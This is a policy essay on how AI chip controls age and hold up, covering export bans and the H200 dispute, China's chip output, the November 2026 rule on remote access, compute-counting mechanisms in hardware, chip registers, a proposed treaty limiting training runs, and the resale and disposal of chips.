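Germany has used auctions to close hard-coal plants. Under a 2020 law, owners named the payment they would accept for each megawatt they shut down, and the regulator chose the cheapest offers after allowing for the CO₂ each closure would save. The maximum payment fell over time, and owners who waited too long risked compulsory closure without compensation. The first auction closed 11 plants totalling 4.8 gigawatts for €317 million, or about €66,000 per megawatt. The winners included Moorburg, a large plant in Hamburg that had opened only in 2015.

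Moorburg's early closure shows that an auction attracts the plants that earn least, whatever their age. This keeps the cost down, but some of the money may go to plants that would soon have closed anyway. For plants that burn lignite, a cheaper and dirtier coal, the government negotiated €4.35 billion in compensation with two companies. It also set 2038 as the deadline for ending all coal power.

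Britain announced an end date for coal power in 2015 and did not pay owners to close their plants. A tax on carbon had already made coal unattractive, and the last plant shut on 30 September 2024, after running for more than 55 years. An end date works well when the plants are old and already losing money.

A megawatt can supply about 710 H100s. Buying them out at the used price of $18,500 each would cost $13 million, more than a hundred times what Germany paid per megawatt of coal power. A megawatt's worth of V100s would cost only about $90,000. For computing power equal to one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, a government would pay about $440 for V100s but over $18,000 for A100s. An auction would therefore collect V100s first, and these are the chips a developer of advanced AI would miss least.

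A government would also have to destroy the chips it bought. The US "cash for clunkers" scheme of 2009, which paid people to replace nearly 700,000 old cars, required dealers to wreck the engines so that nobody could put the cars back on the road. A similar scheme for chips would probably miss the ones that matter most, because someone who had hidden chips to train a forbidden model would be unlikely to sell them.

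Fixed end dates would work faster with chips than with coal plants. Germany's law gave the last coal plants 18 years, a little under half of a typical plant's life. The same share of a chip's six-year life is less than three years. A longer wait would spare most owners a loss but give buyers more time to stock up on exempt chips.

Prices of old chips can also fall quickly. Used V100s like those in the Cambridge cluster lost about three-quarters of their value between 2024 and March 2026. A government that had waited until March 2026 to buy them would have paid much less, but the chips would have stayed in use longer.

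## How long compute controls stay effective

Most compute controls leave existing chips with their owners, so the effect of a control changes as those chips age. Ageing hardware does much more to help a government keep its lead over another country than to help it keep anyone from exceeding a fixed amount of computing power.

### Bans on selling new chips

An export ban shrinks a country's share of the world's compute faster when the world's stock is growing faster. Suppose a country owns 5% of the stock, can't get any more chips, and keeps all its existing ones running. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the country's share falls to 2% after one year and 0.8% after two. If the stock grows only 1.3-fold a year, the share is still 3% after two years.

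A country under a chip ban can still do everything it could do on the day the ban began, and better algorithms let it do more each year with the same chips. The ban can stop it from matching its rivals' largest training runs or serving as many users, but not from eventually training a model as good as today's.

Some chips also get past bans. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. At the power figures used earlier, that is about 1.1 million chips if all were H100s, or the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s if all were B200s. Some may have arrived before the restrictions covered them, but the total is at least as large as Chinese companies' known holdings at the end of 2025.

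Prosecutors have caught only a small part of the trade in smuggled chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips, or 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips last as long as any others, so a year of weak enforcement can add to a country's computing power for most of a decade.

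### The dispute over the H200

In November 2025 the Trump administration refused to let Nvidia sell China a cut-down Blackwell chip. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, the best chip of the previous generation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its default had been to refuse such licences, but it now reviewed each application on its merits.

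According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, sellers could export no more than half as much processing power as they shipped to customers in the United States. They also had to describe how the buyer would keep military users from reaching the chips remotely. The rule in the Federal Register required an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it left the United States. Since the chips had to enter the country for testing, they would presumably incur a 25% tariff, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains.

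IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argued against large sales, partly because the H200 was not yet obsolete. Chips usually stay in frontier use for about four years, so IFP expected developers to use Hopper chips throughout 2026, and the H200 perhaps for longer. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips.

IFP also estimated that a Chinese developer using H200s could build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50% more money. It estimated that inference on H200s would cost between about the same as on Blackwell chips and five times as much, depending on the workload. Nvidia advertised a 30-fold advantage for Blackwell, but IFP points out that Nvidia compared 4-bit models on Blackwell with 8-bit models on the H200, chose a workload that suits very large racks, and ignored the H200's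 lower price.

The four-year figure supports a ban less strongly than these cost estimates do. It describes developers who could buy any chip, whereas Chinese developers must choose among the chips they can get, so the H200 could stay in China's largest training runs for much longer than four years. A four-year life could also end in either 2026 or 2028, because the H200 came out in March 2024 but uses the same processor as the H100 of 2022.

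IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026, and that unlimited H200 sales to China would reduce this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. These ratios cover only one year's chips. Epoch AI estimates the ratio for all chips since 2022 at about seven to one, so unlimited sales would have narrowed the overall American lead, but not to as little as 1.2 to one.

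Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Supporters of the sales add that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also depend on its software, and that money spent on those chips doesn't go to Huawei. IFP replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's. It also expected the Chinese government to keep steering buyers towards Chinese chips whatever the US government did.

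Few of the chips reached China. In July 2026 the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the number was very small (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing admitted the first ones in August. Each approved company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Most had to stay in Hong Kong, which couldn't supply enough power for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

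On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). It had sold $2.4 billion of them in its latest quarter and left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips. The 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong would have cost about $15 billion, which is hard to reconcile with those sales, so the number in storage may be much smaller.

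Both sides of the dispute had expected Chinese companies to buy many H200s if Washington allowed it. IFP was right that Beijing would protect Chinese chipmakers, but that protection made IFP's scenario of unlimited sales unrealistic. Beijing's protection also weakens the case for allowing sales, because American chips can't keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia if Beijing won't let those developers buy them.

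### China's own chips

An export ban becomes less effective as the target country learns to make its own chips. China can make good chips, but not many. In late 2025 the H200 had about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, and 50% more memory bandwidth. Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027, more than three and a half years after its release. IFP adds that Huawei's software is prone to faults, especially in large clusters.

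IFP put China's output at 1% to 4% of American production in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026. It also cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would make 2.75 times as many processors for Huawei in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. That is nearly fourfold growth a year, faster than the world's recent growth. But even if China kept up that pace while American production grew 2.5-fold a year, China would need three to four years to go from 2% of American production to 10%. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory could slow China's growth and make this take longer.

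By August 2026 Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market, according to James. This is partly because few foreign chips were arriving. When chips are scarce, a large share of the market can still be a small amount of computing power. Chinese designers also lost some access to foreign factories in November. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung now need a US licence to make advanced chips designed in China. That should send more orders to SMIC, which already can't meet demand.

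The export ban is therefore likely to keep limiting China's computing power until at least the late 2020s, although smuggling has weakened the ban. The longer it lasts, the more its effect will depend on controls on chipmaking machines.

### How fixed performance limits age

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

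An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. IFP notes that this is almost ten times the limit above which a chip needs a licence. Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its performance per square millimetre.

Chip designers respond to a fixed limit by building chips that fall just below it. The A800 and H800 had slower links than the chips they replaced but about the same processing power. The October 2023 revision changed the measurements so that the limits covered both chips, and required sellers to notify the government before exporting certain chips just under the new limits. The H20 that followed had about a sixth of the H200's processing power but faster memory than an H100, which made it much more useful for inference than one would expect from its TPP.

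A fixed limit also starts to cover ordinary products over time. By 2023 the fastest gaming cards had passed the limits meant for data-centre chips, and the revision exempted chips for consumer use. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* noted press reports that the government would update the rules at least once a year.

Compute thresholds for training runs become outdated in a similar way. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would, two years later, cover runs a sixteenth the size of the new largest. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European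 threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead lower such limits as algorithms improve. Lowering the limit suits a regulator that wants to prevent a dangerous ability, while raising it as training runs grow suits one that wants to supervise only the leading developers. A fixed limit will eventually be wrong for either purpose.

### Limits on rented access

Chinese companies were long able to get around the export ban by renting chips in other countries. In May 2026, the American government confirmed that its rules already covered chips that Chinese companies bought for their own overseas subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one. By that month, the House of Representatives had passed a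 bill that would give the government explicit power over remote access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, noted that industry and foreign governments had objected to the bill and that it is difficult to treat a cloud service as an export.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 avoids some of that difficulty by controlling the chips themselves. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s or roughly 200 B300s (around three racks). Garcia Herrero considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any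 AI data centre.

The rule treats separate data centres as one if their owner links them to share work. It also covers later changes in how chips are used, so an owner who buys chips to serve local customers needs a licence before using them to serve Chinese customers. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence regardless of who will use them, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the existing restrictions.

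The owner of a rented chip can close a customer's account in minutes and rent the chip to someone else the next day. If a Chinese company has bought the chip and installed it in China, nobody outside the country can do this. Withdrawing access leaves the customer with none of the rented computing power, so the effect doesn't depend on how long chips last, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

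American officials can't directly close an account at a Malaysian data centre. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat works because chips become obsolete. An operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation has to comply, but one that is content with its present chips has much less to lose. The rule would also be less effective if another country began selling competitive chips.

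Nvidia began restricting its customers even before the rule. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company required cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. After the rule, Nvidia temporarily stopped shipments to partners in Southeast Asia, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

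The rule had visible effects within weeks. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, abandoned a $150 million deal to access Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled. That would rent about 200,000 B300s for a year at $7.19 an hour each, the late-November price reported in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026).

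Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November, but now may not do so until 2027. The rule is only one cause of that delay, because American developers have also made it harder to train other models on their models' answers. In the meantime, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let it perform as well as much larger ones.

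The rule is likely to restrict training more than inference. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected providers without crossing the threshold at any of them. It would struggle to train a large model on these chips but could easily use them to answer its own customers' requests. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train at home and run inference abroad. Closing this gap would require providers to share information about their customers, which Ansari identifies as the hard part of customer checks.

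### Mechanisms built into new chips

Governments could instead require every new chip to carry a mechanism that records what the chip does or stops it from running without a licence. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level measures and found that those most needed for a treaty were the least ready.

One design would put thousands of security blocks on each chip. Each block would hold an allowance of computation that shrinks with use, and the chip would stop when the allowance ran out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Because the blocks are spread across the chip, an attacker would have to defeat many of them, but no protective casing surrounds them all. Another design would use a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to inspect everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This processor would be easier to protect but would be a single point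 of failure, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would need another four years to become widespread. The second period depends on how fast the compute stock grows. If the stock grows by a factor of *G* each year and nobody retires any chips, the share without the mechanism *n* years after it becomes standard is

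*G*⁻ⁿ

The table assumes that every chip sold after mid-2026, when the stock was about 31 million H100-equivalents, carries the mechanism.

| Years later | Uncovered share if *G* = 2.5 | Uncovered share if *G* = 1.3 | Uncovered amount, million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 77% | 31 |
| 2 | 16% | 59% | 31 |
| 3 | 6% | 46% | 31 |
| 4 | 3% | 35% | 31 |

For the uncovered share to fall to 10% in four years, the stock has to grow about 1.8-fold a year. Four years is therefore a cautious estimate if growth stays fast, but too short if growth slows below that rate.

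The uncovered amount falls only as chips fail or their owners retire them. With 94% of the stock covered after three years, regulators can see where most AI computing happens. For preventing a secret training run, however, the uncovered amount matters more than the share, as Scher and colleagues argue. The 31 million H100-equivalents left uncovered are nearly 2,000 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.

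Delaying the mechanism permanently enlarges this exempt stock. Suppose the compute stock grows 2.5-fold a year for two more years and then 1.3-fold a year for three, reaching 426 million H100-equivalents. If every new chip had the mechanism from the start, 7% of the final stock would be exempt. If the mechanism arrived two years late, 46% would be exempt, because the chips added during the two years of fast growth would lack it. Even with the shortest development time in Ansari's estimate, 18 months, the exempt stock would quadruple at the recent rate of growth.

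### Updating chips already in use

A software update could add monitoring to some existing chips without waiting for owners to replace them. The H100 already counts operations, memory use and traffic to other chips, and regulators could have Nvidia adapt these counters to report what the chip is doing. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but also the weakest against a determined owner, because Nvidia built the counters to find faults and an owner can access them through the chip's control software.

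An update could still cover a large part of the stock quickly. If Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle still held 71% of the stock and updated all their chips, the uncovered amount would fall from 31 million H100-equivalents to about 9 million. Nvidia, Google and Amazon would each need to write an update for their own designs. Owners who wanted to avoid monitoring could keep using the older software.

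Regulators can also monitor a data centre without changing its chips. Cloud companies already record which customers use which chips and for how long. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using such records and measurements of power and chip activity. Nobody has shown that the software works against customers who disguise what they are running.

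Power readings alone are a poor guide to what a data centre is doing. BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. That is not much more than one modern rack draws, and a weather simulation could use the same amount.

These methods suit the companies that own most of the world's chips and have reputations and future chip orders to protect, but they do little about owners who hide chips. Ansari argues that even purpose-built hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can be made fully secure against a government that physically possesses it. That standard is sensible, but it works only if inspectors can visit the chip and check the seal.

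### Registers and a treaty on existing chips

A register of chip owners is easiest to keep for new chips. It becomes less accurate as chips are resold, unless the law requires someone to report each sale. A register started today would already have gaps, because Epoch AI could not identify the owner of 22% of the computing power in its data.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 would cover existing chips as well as new ones. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission.

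To find their chips, the countries would first combine sales records, compulsory reports from owners, intelligence, power readings, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would then gather the chips into monitored data centres, where inspectors would check whether they were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. Dismantling the chips is a more drastic alternative.

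Old chips matter a great deal when limits are this low. At half its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 would need 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so about 390 of them could do it in a month. About 2,500 A100s running at half their 16-bit speed could do the same. Those A100s would cost about $14 million at the prices Cao and colleagues found in March 2026, and would draw only about two megawatts. A single server with eight H100s would reach 10²² operations in 15 days. The new American rule, which has a very different aim, lets a Chinese company rent enough chips in one data centre without a licence to exceed the treaty's upper limit in about two weeks.

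Gathering chips would be expensive but not impossibly so. At late November 2026 rental prices, an H100 earned about $2.25 an hour after running costs, so taking a million of them out of service for a month would cost their owners about $1.6 billion, not counting transport and installation. The largest sites already hold a big share of the world's chips, so inspectors could visit those sites instead of having the chips moved.

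Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would have serious drawbacks. It would give up some benefits of better AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI. It could also expose secrets to inspectors and give governments powers that an authoritarian one might abuse. They accept that it does not yet have enough political support, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it despite these drawbacks. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or that developers can manage it without a halt, will reach a different conclusion.

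Gomes raises another objection, though about restrictions on open models and not this treaty. Strict limits with no legal alternative can drive people to hidden computers and illegal suppliers, where nobody can see what they are doing. The treaty would reduce that pressure by letting people keep using existing models, but not for a government determined to build a more powerful one.

The hardest problem is the chips that inspectors would miss. Even if they found 99% of the 31 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 310,000 would be nearly 800 times the number needed to exceed the limit in a month. Hidden chips would also stay useful for years, because a ban on better models would remove much of the competition that normally makes old chips obsolete. The treaty would therefore depend at least as much on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and its limits on research as on counting chips.

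### Resale, bankruptcy and disposal

Governments are most likely to lose track of chips when the chips change hands. The November US rule applies to later transfers outside the United States, even if the chip's holder took no part in the original sale. But a sale between two American companies is not an export, so a chip can pass through several of them without the government knowing who holds it.

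Requiring both parties to report each sale, with the chips' serial numbers, would close much of that gap. If a report cost $20 per chip in staff time, that would be about 0.3% of the price of a used A100. Reports would cost $6 million in a year when 300,000 chips changed hands. The same $20 would be 40% of the price of a V100 that sells for $50, so regulators might exempt chips below a certain speed. Smugglers would not file honest reports, but investigators would still know who had last held a missing chip legally.

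Bankruptcy sales are easier to supervise because a court usually has to approve them, and it could require the buyer to name the chips' destination and main users. Many neoclouds also already need their lenders' consent to sell GPU servers, so the lenders can block a sale and have a reason to know where the chips are.

Slow approval could cost creditors a lot. Global Crossing's sale took about 16 months to close after the buyers agreed to it. If the price of used chips fell by a quarter each year, the same delay would cost creditors nearly a third of the chips' value, although the chips could keep earning rent in the meantime. Regulators could avoid much of this loss by approving likely buyers in advance, but that would leave fewer bidders. Lenders who expected lower recoveries as a result would charge neoclouds more for loans.

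Disposal rules would cost owners much more for newer chips than for the oldest ones. An owner who has to destroy a 16-gigabyte V100 loses perhaps $50, but destroying an H100 could mean losing $18,500. Requiring all owners to destroy chips when they retire them would therefore encourage them to keep the chips running or hide them. A better rule would let owners choose between a reported sale and certified destruction.

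A government could also buy used chips as they come up for sale. Standard Mobile Company estimates this trade at $4.2 billion over 2025 and 2026, so buying the chips would cost about $2 billion a year, far less than the roughly $570 billion needed to buy the whole stock. But a large new buyer would raise prices, which would lead more owners to sell and encourage dealers to import chips. A buy-back would also miss hidden chips, so it makes most sense as compensation for owners whose chips a new rule has made unusable.

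### Whether time is running out

Ansari argues that governments have a limited period in which to build controls into hardware. The controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and they could take about as long to develop and spread as that concentration will last. The two stages add up to five and a half to eight years, so work that began in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and colleagues also expect an agreement to become harder as chips spread and more countries learn to make them.

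This argument is weaker on manufacturing. China's output is still so small that a few companies are likely to dominate production into the 2030s, but a control that takes eight years to spread would leave little time to spare.

The stock of exempt chips is a better reason to act soon. At recent growth rates, it multiplies by 2.5 with each year of delay, and a mechanism introduced after growth has slowed would leave a much larger share of the total stock uncovered.

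Other controls don't have the same deadline. A government can limit rented access at any time and see an effect within weeks, as the November rule showed. It can also start recording sales at any time, although it won't recover records of the sales it missed. For a treaty with strict limits on training, better algorithms may be a more urgent problem than new chips, because they reduce the number of chips someone would need to hide.

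American policy has changed much faster than chips wear out. The government issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce it, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. It approved sales of the H200 chip in principle in December 2025, and less than a year later Nvidia had stopped shipping it. A later government can tighten a loose rule, but it can't easily recover the chips already sold. The advantage gained from a period of strict rules doesn't last if the next government allows the sales.
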